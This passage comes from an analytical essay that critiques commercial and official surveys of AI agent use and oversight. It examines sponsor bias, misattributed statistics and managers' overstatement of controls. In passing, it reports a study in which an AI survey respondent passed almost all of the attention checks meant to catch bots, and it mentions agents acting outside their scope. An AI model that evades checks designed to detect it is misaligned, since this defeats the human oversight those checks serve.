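| The mean applies only to the 45% of firms that use AI | −1.7 million |

The third row matters because UK firms supply a third of the respondents but make up less than a tenth of the firms. A US mean of 25 and a UK mean of 60 would give a combined mean of almost 37, close to the published mean, but the total would be 2.4 million. Gravitee could have avoided this problem by calculating each country's total separately, and may have done so.

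The 45% in the last row is DSIT's estimate of the share of large UK businesses that had adopted any AI tools in late 2025, when Gravitee ran its survey. Both surveys set the threshold for a large firm at 250 employees. If Gravitee's respondents all worked at firms with AI, multiplying their mean by the number of large firms in both countries was wrong. Gravitee doesn't say in its method note whether the 750 respondents included people at firms without agents. US firms may also use more AI than UK firms, so the reduction could be smaller.

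The true total could also be higher than three million. A few very large companies may run thousands of agents, and a sample of 750 could easily miss them. Managers may also undercount because they don't know about every agent. We can't tell from this survey whether the total is one million or six million.

Gravitee (2026) claims that 1.5 million of these agents are "at risk of going rogue", a figure it calculated by taking 47% of three million. But CSO Online describes the 47% as a mean, which suggests that Gravitee averaged the percentages its respondents gave. That would give a firm with ten agents as much weight as a firm with a thousand. If the small firm leaves 90% of its agents unmonitored and the large one 10%, the mean is 50%, although only about 11% of their combined agents are unmonitored.

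CSO Online also gives the unmonitored share as 53%, not 47%. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone may have reported the monitored share as the unmonitored one. Gravitee's unmonitored shares for five industries range from 42% to 50%, which fits 47% better.

Gravitee repeated the survey in June 2026, again with 750 respondents. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* that respondents reported 7,239,650 agents. They would have needed an average of almost 10,000 agents each to reach that total. Gravitee much more likely multiplied a mean by the number of firms again. If it used the same 85,250 firms, the new mean was about 85 agents per firm. Gravitee concluded that the number of agents appears to be doubling every six months.

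Firms probably added agents in those six months, perhaps very quickly. But 18 respondents each reporting 2,000 agents, when none had before, could also account for the whole increase in the mean from 37 to 85. Readers can't tell from an exact total whether it depends on so few answers.

### The same flaw in cybercrime surveys

Surveys of the cost of cybercrime had the same problem long before there were surveys about AI agents. Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley concluded that one or two answers often accounted for most of an estimate, and that the results should not be trusted at all.

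Their argument starts with how unevenly some things are distributed. If a pollster asks 1,000 random people how they will vote, each answer matters equally. But if the pollster asks about their wealth instead, about ten of them will belong to the richest 1%, who own around a third of all US household wealth. The estimate for that third depends on about ten answers, even though the sample represents the population perfectly, so another random sample of 1,000 could give a very different mean.

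Errors make matters worse because they do not cancel out. Respondents can exaggerate a loss without limit, but they cannot report one below zero. In 1983 a single wrongly recorded answer in a Federal Reserve survey added $1 trillion, or 10%, to the estimate of US household wealth. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two of about 5,000 answers from a survey of identity theft. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate, roughly tripling it.

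Scaling survey answers up to a whole population magnifies each mistake. When a survey of 1,000 people represents 200 million, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimated national loss. The Commission's estimates for identity theft were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. Florêncio and Herley thought it more likely that the estimates were noisy than that crime had fallen sharply and then risen again.

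The same applies to counts of agents, except that a manager may be unaware of half the company's agents, while a fraud victim usually knows that money is missing. Widespread undercounting could therefore offset some of the exaggeration, though nobody knows how much.

Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the mean with the median, the middle answer when all are ranked. A mean far above the median shows that a few large answers dominate. For US wealth the ratio is about 4, and they argue that anything more concentrated needs an infeasibly large sample. Gravitee's mean of 36.9 agents would fail this test if the median firm had fewer than about nine. Gravitee could easily publish the median so that readers could check.

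In its official statistics, DSIT stopped reporting the mean cost of cyber breaches in 2026 because a few large answers distort it, and it advises against scaling its cost figures up to the whole economy. The median business put the cost of its worst breach at £0, while the most expensive 5% of cases cost £4,000 or more. But DSIT still estimates that UK businesses suffered 5.19 million cyber crimes in a year. It bases that estimate on a mean of 19 per affected business, although the median was three. By Florêncio and Herley's test, the estimate is less reliable than the one for American wealth.

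A percentage is safer, because one respondent among 750 can shift it by only about 0.13 percentage points, whatever the answer. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), a reply to the paper, proposes a small exception for some security surveys, although its author had written that such surveys had too many flaws to serve as evidence. Surveys that ask whether a company has a kill switch deserve at least part of such an exception, because a single typing error cannot badly distort their results. A biased sample still can.

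### Did companies lose trust in agents within a month?

In October 2026 VentureBeat reported a drop in the share of companies that either let agents make some changes to live software after automated tests but no human review, or were building systems to allow it within a year. The share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

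Both percentages leave out organisations that don't deploy autonomous agents. In August these were 16% of the 140 respondents, which leaves about 118. VentureBeat surveyed 108 enterprises in July, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). If a similar share of those had no agents, about 91 remain. The margin of error for a difference between two independent random samples is

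1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 91 + 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 118) ≈ 0.126

or about 13 points. The fall of 19 points is larger than that, and would be even if the July group were considerably smaller. Only with about 25 or fewer organisations in July would the fall come within the margin. So if these had been random samples, chance alone would be a poor explanation.

Each month's survey drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The samples were therefore not random, and VentureBeat did not go back to the same organisations. The two groups may simply have come from different kinds of company.

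Plumb considers one such difference, the share of respondents with the final say over AI purchases, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. This cannot explain the fall, because having more of these decision-makers should have pushed the August result up slightly. Among those whose organisations deploy agents, the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes was 88% in July and 61% in August, higher than the overall figure in both months.

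A more worrying result in the same article is that the share of respondents using OpenAI's tool for testing AI systems rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Sampling error would not account for a jump of 28 points, and large companies rarely adopt new software that fast. It seems more likely that the August survey attracted more of OpenAI's customers, or that VentureBeat changed the question. If the July and August respondents used such different tools, they may well have also differed in how much they let their agents do.

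The two percentages could differ even if no organisation had changed its policy, so they do not establish the "meaningful shift within the surveyed organizations" that Plumb concludes they show. Plumb's caution that the results do not necessarily describe the wider market is better supported.

A change in the denominator can also create an apparent trend. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put the June figure at two-thirds of 157 enterprises, a base that appears to include organisations without agents. The later figures, 75% in July and 56% in August, exclude them. With those organisations included, the August figure is 47%, and July's would be about 63% if 16% of that month's respondents had no agents. The apparent rise from June to July then disappears, but the fall in August remains.

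### Invented respondents

Some respondents may not be managers. Senior executives are hard to recruit, so their answers are valuable, and it is easy to falsely claim a job title online. Screening questions often reveal which answer will let a person continue.

In April 2025, US prosecutors in New Hampshire announced charges against eight people linked to two market research companies, Op4G and Slice. The indictment alleges that they sold about $10 million worth of fraudulent survey data. Prosecutors say the defendants paid people to pose as genuine respondents and told them how to get past the screening.

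Software can now fake survey answers too. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent that kept a consistent identity throughout a survey. In his 2025 study, it passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. He did not measure how many answers in commercial panels already come from machines, and neither his study nor the indictment is evidence that any particular survey of AI agents contains fake answers.

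Invented respondents would distort rare answers much more than common ones. If 20 of EMA's 202 respondents were invented and all 20 reported an agent acting outside its scope, removing them would lower the result only from 65% to 61%. But in the same survey 3.5% of respondents, or seven organisations, said they most often first heard of such behaviour from a customer or partner. Seven invented respondents could account for that entire figure. Florêncio and Herley make the same argument about real respondents who lie. If 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% falsely say they have, half of the reported victims may be imaginary.

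Telephone surveys are harder to fake, at least for now. DSIT's sample comes from a commercial database of businesses, and Ipsos conducted 96% of the business interviews by phone. In those interviews, an impostor would have to answer the company's own telephone. A supervisor listened in on at least a tenth of them. For the online interviews, Ipsos checked job titles and looked for respondents who rushed or gave the same answer every time.

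### What official surveys find

The UK government's information security surveys from 2012 to 2015 also used a self-selecting online sample, which leaned towards large businesses. The government then switched to random selection, and DSIT warns against comparing the two series.

In the latest survey, DSIT asked about AI for the first time. Respondents chose the statement that best described their organisation's use of AI tools "at any level and for any task". Among businesses, 21% had adopted some tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Another 45% said AI was not relevant to them. Adoption was 39% among medium-sized businesses and 45% among large ones.

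The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey also starts from a register of employers, and covers small firms as well as large ones. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. About one in ten said yes that autumn. When the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, the share rose to roughly one in six. Almost none of that increase can reflect a real rise in adoption, since it came with the change in wording.

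Commercial surveys report far higher use than DSIT's survey does. Kiteworks' survey from the end of 2025 found 96%, while DSIT's found 21% at about the same time. The gap is partly due to company size. Firms with fewer than ten employees make up 81% of UK businesses with staff, whereas nearly all of Kiteworks' respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 people. The gap falls from 75 points to 51 if we count only DSIT's large businesses. It would probably be smaller still for companies with over 1,000 employees, but DSIT doesn't publish a figure for them.

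Definitions do less to explain the remaining gap. DSIT's wording is very broad, covering everything from ChatGPT to machine learning systems that a company builds itself, so a narrower question would have produced a lower figure and a wider gap. The Census Bureau's older wording may have lowered its figure, because an office that used a chatbot to write emails could reasonably have answered no.

Other differences could explain some of the gap. DSIT's survey covers only the UK, and its respondents may not know what their colleagues use. It also included just 155 large businesses, so the 45% has a margin of error of about 8 points, or somewhat more after weighting. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 45% and 96%. The most likely remaining explanation is that people whose companies use AI are much more willing to answer surveys about it, or that panels and screening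 favour them.

Adoption has also risen since DSIT's interviews. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that among businesses with ten or more employees, the share using at least one AI technology almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026. This supports the commercial surveys' general claim that AI use is growing quickly, but the data don't show how many of those businesses run agents.

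The official and commercial results are closer on safeguards. DSIT asked businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it whether they had specific cyber security practices to manage its risks. Of these, 24% did, 38% said they might introduce them within a year and 31% had no plans to. Many businesses that are only considering AI don't need such practices yet, so the share among actual users is probably higher. But it can't be much above 35%, even if every business with such practices had already adopted AI (24% of 31 is about 7.4, out of 21). Deloitte's figure for mature governance of agents is similar, at 21%, although "mature" governance is a far more demanding standard than having some practices in place.

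DSIT's AI questions and the Census Bureau's standard question on AI use do not cover stopping an agent, so the surveys with the best samples cannot confirm or refute the commercial figures on kill switches.

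## Do sponsors shape the results?

Readers who want figures on stopping agents have to rely on organisations that mostly have something to sell. Some sponsors say openly what they expected to find. Rory Blundell, chief executive of Gravitee, which sells software for governing agents, told CSO Online that the "working hypothesis" behind the company's survey was that businesses had not yet caught up with agent governance. He added, "The research validates that."

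A sponsor can shape a survey's results without falsifying data, because the ordinary choices it makes between the first idea and the press release can all push the results in the same direction. Nothing suggests that Gravitee falsified its data.

### Where the sponsor has a say

Sponsors pick the topic of a survey. The Cloud Security Alliance published surveys for three vendors between February and April 2026, and each reported a weakness in the area where its sponsor sells software. Together they make a rough experiment, because the researcher stayed the same while the sponsor changed. Strata sells identity software, and in the survey it commissioned, *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. Token Security sells software for discovering agents, and 82% of respondents to its survey had found agents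 they didn't know about. Zenity sells AI security software, and the Cloud Security Alliance reported from Zenity's survey that many organisations lacked consistent checks on what agents may do while they run.

Sponsors can also shape results through question wording and answer options. Okta asked software buyers how much controls for agents, including its own access product XAA, would influence what they buy and renew. Okta reports that 76% foresaw a critical or strong influence and 22% a moderate positive one, which leaves about 2% for all other answers. Respondents can say that a feature would sway them without committing to buy anything.

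A figure can also look higher when it is a percentage of a subgroup instead of the whole sample. Pogorelec reports that 87% of Avanade's respondents wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and that 91% of "that same group" wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. Those 91% make up about 79% of all respondents.

Publishers also choose which survey result to headline. VentureBeat led its June survey with the 54% of enterprises that "have already had an AI agent incident", but that figure combines the 18% that had a confirmed incident with the 36% that had a near miss, which they caught before it did harm. Gravitee changed its headline measure between surveys. In February it used the share of agents that nobody monitors, which was 47%. In June, as Mitchell reports, it used the share that can act without approval, about 34%, and described those agents as operating without human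 oversight. Someone may well be monitoring an agent that needs no approval, so the lower June figure is not evidence that oversight improved.

Finally, a sponsor decides whether to publish the questionnaire. Gravitee's releases on its 88% incident figure don't separate firms that experienced an incident from those that only suspected one. Without the answer options, readers can't tell whether Gravitee asked respondents to choose between the two.

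### Does the gap match the product?

Some sponsors that aren't vendors also have a stake in the results. The table compares four kinds of sponsor by what they sell and the gap they report. The Rubrik row comes from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a study of 804 senior managers at organisations that all run agents. Rubrik, a data protection company, supported the study.

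| Kind of sponsor | Example | What it sells | Gap it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vendor | Rubrik, with Economist Enterprise | Data recovery, and software for undoing agents' mistakes | Only 30% have robust, fully tested ways to reverse an agent's actions |
| Security vendor | Gravitee | Software for managing agents | 47% of agents lack monitoring and security |
| Consultancy | Deloitte | Consulting and audit | Only 21% have mature governance |
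| Consultancy | Avanade | IT consulting | 87% need a better way to approve, monitor and control AI |
| Professional association | ISACA | Training and credentials | 56% don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system |
| Publisher | VentureBeat | Journalism and a conference | Only 32% give every agent its own identity |

In the first five rows, the findings closely match what the sponsors sell. Rubrik's match is the closest, since Economist Enterprise also reports that companies spend 55% of their security budgets on prevention and 45% on response and recovery, and treats this as an imbalance. Consultancies find immature governance, which clients often hire consultants to fix, and a training body finds that professionals lack knowledge.

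VentureBeat fits the pattern least. It asked respondents about their buying plans, information that security vendors would want and that may help VentureBeat sell conference sponsorship. But it also reported two results that a specialist vendor would be unlikely to publicize: specialist agent-security products have very little presence, and companies rate the tools they already have at 4.2 out of 5.

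None of this shows that a figure is wrong. Rubrik may have built software for undoing agents' mistakes because its customers had told it they couldn't undo them. A company that works on a problem every day also tends to know what to ask about it.

Vendors don't consistently report the most alarming numbers. Economist Enterprise found that 98% of organisations had experienced a "disruptive" incident involving an agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the incident rate was 65% in the Token survey (*82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 2026) and 47% in the Zenity survey. NeuralTrust, which has as much to gain from alarm as any of them, reported a breach at only one organisation in five. Different definitions probably account for most of this spread. A breach is narrower than an incident, and Economist Enterprise's release doesn't define "disruptive".

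The incentive probably does more harm through the questions that surveys leave out. The ten questions compared earlier are about stopping agents, but none covers who has the authority to do it. Vendors can't sell that authority as software, so they have little reason to pay for a question about it. Gravitee came closest in June, when it found that just 7% of organisations had named one person accountable for the behaviour of their agents.

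### Two questions that are hard to answer no

In Avanade's survey, 87% of managers said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. A manager with excellent controls can still want better ones. The question, as Pogorelec reports it, also combines three activities, so a manager who finds approvals too slow and one who finds them too lax would both say yes.

Many respondents were apparently impatient. About 79% of the sample wanted both faster authorisation and more effective controls. If the 87% for the whole sample and the 91% for those who wanted faster authorisation come from the same question about controls, then roughly 60% of the other respondents wanted more effective controls (8 percentage points out of 13). People who wanted speed would then be much more likely to ask for "more effective" controls. That fits frustration with slow approvals at least as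 well as alarm about agents. It would also fit the well-known tendency of some people to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes.

The overall figure of 87% also depends on who took part. Among companies with revenue of $500 million to $5 billion, 90% wanted a better approach, compared with 70% of larger companies. About 85% of the respondents must therefore have come from the smaller companies. With an even split, the overall figure would have been 80%.

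In the same survey, 25% of companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. This result is more useful because the question was about something that had happened, and a manager with good controls could answer no.

Caylent, which builds and runs systems for companies on Amazon's cloud, used a survey question that almost nobody could answer with a no. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) is based on a poll of 200 senior leaders at large US and Canadian organisations by the research firm Censuswide. Of these, 98% said there were conditions under which they would let agents change live systems on their own. A leader had to reject every possible set of conditions to be in the other 2%, or four people, so even one who would insist on five years of faultless trials would count in the 98%.

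Agents were also already running autonomously in production at 119 of the 200 organisations (59.5%), whose leaders could hardly say that no conditions would make this acceptable. If all 119 were among the 196 who said that some conditions would, the question was open for only the other 81, of whom 77 agreed. All 200 were already exploring agents, as Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) also notes. Caylent offers this 100% as evidence that adoption has become "table stakes", but a screening question seems a much more likely explanation.

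Caylent concludes that the barrier is "architecture, not willingness". The 98% figure can't support that, because a condition may be so strict that it amounts to a refusal. Caylent also reports that 83% place guardrails on an "equal or higher footing" than model intelligence. This figure combines two answers, and the release doesn't give the share who ranked guardrails higher.

A finding that companies will adopt AI agents under certain conditions suits a services company better than a frightening gap in oversight would, since it implies that customers are ready to proceed but need help meeting those conditions. Millares (2026) drew the same lesson in a trade press article, *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*, telling consultancies and security providers that Caylent's findings pointed to a growing opportunity to sell services.

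### The path of the 88%

Gravitee's survey asked whether an organisation had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to an AI agent in the past 12 months, and 88% said yes. Under this wording, false alarms count. A company that monitors its agents closely may have more suspicions to report than one that doesn't.

Gravitee's first release, on 4 February 2026, referred to incidents that firms had experienced or suspected. But in March it wrote that over 80% of firms in every major industry were reporting "security breaches and data leaks", and that more than 90% of healthcare organisations "have experienced" an incident. On 9 April, Gravitee (2026) announced a new product with "88% of Firms Report Security Incidents" in the headline, and mentioned suspected incidents only in the text below.

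Later that month VentureBeat wrote that 88% had "reported AI agent security incidents". It named Gravitee as the source, but the sentence appeared in an article about VentureBeat's own survey of 108 enterprises, which gave no incident rate for those enterprises. The news site Claw Times restated this as 88% of enterprises having "experienced" incidents, still crediting Gravitee. In another article, Claw Times listed the 88% first among "headline figures from VentureBeat".

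VentureBeat has produced only one incident rate of its own, the 54% from June. A reader who also attributed the 88% to VentureBeat would conclude that incidents had dropped steeply within months. No-Code IRL's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* makes the opposite mistake and credits VentureBeat's 54%, including its split into 18% and 36%, to Gravitee.

Other articles associate the 88% figure with still more sources. Intelligibberish's *The Agentic AI Security Crisis* (2026) presents it in an account of a report by Cisco, the networking company, although the same site had linked it to the correct report five days earlier in *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026). *Your Agents Are Already Out of Bounds* attributes what appears to be the same figure to Akeyless, a security vendor. A reader looking for corroboration could find the figure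 under four names and conclude that four separate surveys had produced it.

### Which way round is the 47%?

Accounts of Gravitee's other famous figure disagree about whether 47% of agents are monitored or unmonitored. Gravitee's releases from February to April all give 47% as the unmonitored share, but CSO Online's 53% implies that it is the monitored share. *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, a post by t49qnsx7qt-kpanks on the programmers' site DEV Community, also implies this, citing Gravitee's full report for the statement that "only 47.1%" of an organisation's agents are monitored or secured.

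Gravitee's shares for five industries, which seemed to favour its own version, turn out to be no independent check. Shadow AI Watch gives the industry mix of the sample behind the full report, which had 919 participants and was apparently separate from the 750 executives. (Two samples would also explain why accounts of the survey's size differ.) Weighting the industry shares by that mix gives

(23.6 × 49.03 + 20.8 × 47.21 + 17.7 × 50.10 + 17.4 × 42.41 + 16.3 × 45.98) ÷ 95.8 ≈ 47.1

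for telecoms, finance, manufacturing, healthcare and transport in that order. The result agrees with the disputed figure to the decimal. Most likely the industry shares are the same data broken down, and if Gravitee's press office put the wrong label on one, it put the wrong label on the other.

The monitored share is probably 47%, although three releases give that as the unmonitored share. The releases count as one source because the later ones may repeat the first, and it is hard to see where CSO Online got its figure of 53% unmonitored if 47% is not the monitored share. Gravitee could resolve this by publishing the survey question. If the releases are wrong, carelessness could explain the error, but a sponsor's eagerness to sell could not, because the error made the problem look slightly smaller than it was.

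### Evidence from medicine

Nobody has compared a large number of sponsored and independent surveys of AI agents. Medical researchers have long compared sponsored and independent studies, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review from the medical research network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that each compared the results of drug or device studies by source of funding.

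Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also less likely to draw conclusions that agreed with their results (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had examined this. Differences in methods, as measured by standard checklists, did not explain why sponsored studies favoured the product more often.

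The review by Lundh and colleagues measures how often results favoured sponsors but doesn't establish how much those results exaggerated a drug's benefit. According to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, 19 papers had looked at the size of the effect, but their results varied and the reviewers could not combine them.

Newer findings are mostly similar. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports results for 409 prominent trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials funded only by industry were therefore about 1.15 times as likely to produce a favourable result, a smaller difference than the odds ratio of 2.9 might suggest.

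*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* is an apparent exception. It reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics and similar ingredients, and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 independently funded trials (64%). The industry rate is 1.26 times the independent rate, almost exactly the Cochrane figure. With only 11 independent trials, the review could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

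Medical Xpress (2017) reports that the Cochrane reviewers said sponsors can influence a study through the framing of questions, study design, analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. A survey sponsor can use all of these methods. A survey's conclusions can also differ from its results, as they can in sponsored studies. For example, Wolters Kluwer asked banks about the area where they felt least prepared, but its press release presented the answers as a count of banks without kill switches.

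The 1.27 figure from medicine does not apply to these surveys. A survey about gaps in control is much less likely than a drug trial to produce a result unfavourable to its sponsor, because there is a gap to report unless every organisation has every control. Trials also face registration rules, published protocols and regulators, which vendors' surveys normally do not. The bias could therefore be larger in these surveys than in medicine, but there is no set of independent surveys to compare them with.

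### The case for the sponsors

Sponsors pay for information that nobody else collects. Aalto University's *SWAI Seminar April 2026* (2026), which presents a review of research on AI adoption, describes industry research as fast and broad, and academic research as slower and narrower but more rigorous and transparent. If an academic team had started designing a careful survey of kill switches in 2025, when industry surveys began to multiply, it might still be analysing its data.

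Some sponsors, including VentureBeat and Kiteworks, also disclose the weaknesses of their own work. Salt Security reported that only 39% of boards were specifically worried about agents acting without human oversight. Osterman Research thought this figure felt too low and should be close to 100%. However, evidence of complacency can help a vendor sell its products just as well as evidence of fear can.

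Another defence of these surveys is that respondents' bias runs against the sponsor's. A security vendor gains when controls look weak, but a manager who wants her company to look competent will overstate its controls. If a vendor's survey still finds that few organisations can stop an agent, the true share might be even lower.

Managers' optimism and a vendor's strict wording may cancel out in particular cases, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to be equal. Suppose 40% of firms can stop their agents, and optimistic managers raise the survey figure to 55%. If the strict wording then lowers it by 5 points, the published figure is 50%, which is too high. If it lowers it by 30 points, the published figure is 25%, which is too low. Readers see only the published figure, so they can't tell in which direction it is wrong.

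The two biases can also push a figure in the same direction. Caylent's respondents may have wanted to look advanced, and Caylent benefits if autonomous agents seem normal, so both had a reason to favour a high figure for agents in production. Headlines that contrast confidence with reality have the same weakness. VentureBeat compared the 82% of executives in Gravitee's survey who trusted their policies to prevent unauthorised actions with the 21% who had a live view of what their agents do. Executives who overstated their confidence would have widened the gap that Gravitee could offer to close.

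## Do respondents overstate the controls they have?

Suppose the manager of the online shop wrongly tells a survey that her company can stop its refund agent. She may know that it can't and not want to admit it, she may be guessing, or she may be thinking of the handbook page on switching the agent off, unaware that nobody built the switch. Survey firms usually promise anonymity to encourage honest answers, but that helps only if she was trying to look competent.

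### Why managers give false answers

Respondents have less reason to exaggerate their controls when a survey is anonymous, because nobody can trace an embarrassing answer back to them. But they can still be mistaken, and someone who believes the handbook describes a working off switch will report having one even if it doesn't work.

An anonymous survey by EY (2025) suggests that respondents can know little about AI controls even when they are willing to report bad news. The 975 respondents were top executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion, and all had some responsibility for AI. 99% reported that their organisation had lost money through AI-related risks, so few can have been trying to hide bad news. Yet when EY asked them to identify the appropriate controls for five AI risks, only 12% on average answered correctly. Chief risk officers scored 11%. The same executives reported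 that their organisations had already put in place an average of seven out of nine responsible-AI measures.

EY decided which answers were correct, and an executive may know that her company has a control without knowing which risk it addresses. But an executive who can't match controls to risks will have trouble judging whether a control works. Her colleagues may not know either. PPC Land's *Most companies run GenAI, almost none can control it, report finds* describes a survey in which 85% of organisations could not verify that they applied their AI controls consistently.

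A policy is also easy to mistake for a control, because most large companies have a policy. Neely's *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (2026) reports that 98% of companies in EY's US poll had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Among those piloting or deploying agents, 47% said someone had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. Zapier's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) reports that 91% of executives say their organisation has a governance framework. If that 91% and the 79% in the title are shares of the same group, at least 70% of executives say both that they have a framework and that employees work around their policies.

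An executive who tells Zapier that her company has a framework is telling the truth. She would be wrong only if she were asked whether the company could prevent something and said yes because it had a framework. Respondents could make the same mistake about incident plans. In a survey covered by Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, nearly three in four organisations were piloting, scaling or running autonomous AI, but only one in five had tested a response plan for AI failures. Many had incident plans they had never adapted for AI.

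Respondents volunteered all these weaknesses, so vanity is probably not the main source of false answers in such surveys. Ignorance and untested policies are harder to rule out, because respondents misled by them don't know that their answers are wrong.

### Answers checked against records

Researchers in other fields have measured the gap between what people say they do and what they actually do. Doctors are a useful comparison because, like survey respondents, they know which answer makes them look competent. In *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999) searched the medical literature from 1980 to 1996 and found ten studies that both asked clinicians how often they followed a guideline and measured it in a comparable way, for example from medical records, prescriptions or visits by actors posing as patients.

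The ten studies allowed 37 comparisons. Clinicians overstated their adherence in 32 of them, and the median overstatement was 27 percentage points. With an error of that size, doctors who reported giving a test to 80% of eligible patients would have given it to 53%.

Poor memory alone probably would not produce this pattern, since random errors should raise some answers and lower others. Adams and colleagues suspected that doctors tended to give the answer they thought they should give. Two of the five exceptions support this. They came from general practitioners in Pakistan who, in the researchers' view, did not know the guidelines, so they could not have adjusted their answers to match. Managers surveyed about agents usually do know which answer looks better, because being able to stop an agent is obviously preferable.

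Some of the 27-point gap may reflect poor records. A doctor can examine a patient and forget to write it down, just as a company can have a working control that nobody has documented. Adams and colleagues thought poor records could not explain such a large and consistent gap. But the 27 points can't simply be subtracted from the results of a survey about AI agents, because the doctors reported how often they did something themselves, while a manager reports whether her whole company has a control.

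Studies of phone and social media use give a different result. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled studies that compared people's reports of their digital media use with logs. The correlation across 66 comparisons was 0.38, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. People's reports therefore accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use.

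Only three of 49 self-reported averages came within 5% of the logged average. The other 46 were evenly split between too high and too low. On average, people reported 1.21 times their logged use, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.54, so people may not have exaggerated overall. Logs can be inaccurate too, since some count an app running in the background as use.

Respondents who don't know the answer can therefore make large errors in both directions, but when one answer is clearly desirable, the errors seem to lean towards it. Even errors that cancel out in the average matter. A survey might find the right share of companies with a kill switch but be wrong about which companies have one. A comparison of incident rates between companies with and without a kill switch could then understate or miss a real difference, because each group would include many companies that belonged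 in the other.

Managers can also misjudge their organisation as a whole. In the World Management Survey, co-founded by the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, interviewers ask managers open questions, such as how they monitor production. The interviewers score the answers on a grid without the managers' knowledge, according to a passage by Bloom and Van Reenen quoted in Econlib (2010). The researchers also asked managers to rate their own firms. Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Management Practice and Productivity* that managers had "little idea" of how well their organisations were managed overall.

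In an interview, a manager can describe a procedure that nobody follows. Even so, the interview scores do seem to be informative. Van Reenen and Scur write that, over 18 years of research, the survey has helped to show how management structures relate to organisations' performance. A manager may also describe accurately what her staff do but have no standard to judge it by. If an interviewer asked the shop's manager to explain how she would stop the refund agent, she might realise while answering that she couldn't stop it.

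*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison closest to AI agents. It describes a trial that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

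For work that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers' later estimate implied 80 minutes with it, but the measured time was 119. They had no obvious reason to lie, and they were judging work they had just done themselves. The measured time also depends partly on self-report, because the developers recorded their own working times. But a time noted after each task should be much more accurate than a general impression at the end of the study, and the researchers had screen recordings of much of the work.

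The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the data weak evidence for the size of any effect. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

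The developers' original estimates were still inaccurate, but AI tools have since improved, which makes it harder to say how wrong such estimates are today. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. However, the only study METR knew of that had compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure was its own trial of 16 developers.

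Estimating how long work would have taken without AI is harder than saying whether a kill switch exists. A manager who has watched a successful test of the switch can answer reliably, but one who has never seen a test must estimate what would happen in an emergency. That estimate is much more like the one the developers got wrong.

### Executives, security chiefs and staff

Surveys of AI agents seldom include records to check the answers against, but some ask people in different jobs about the same subject. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in March 2026. Among executives, 65% described their organisation's AI policies as "very clear", compared with 43% of workers.

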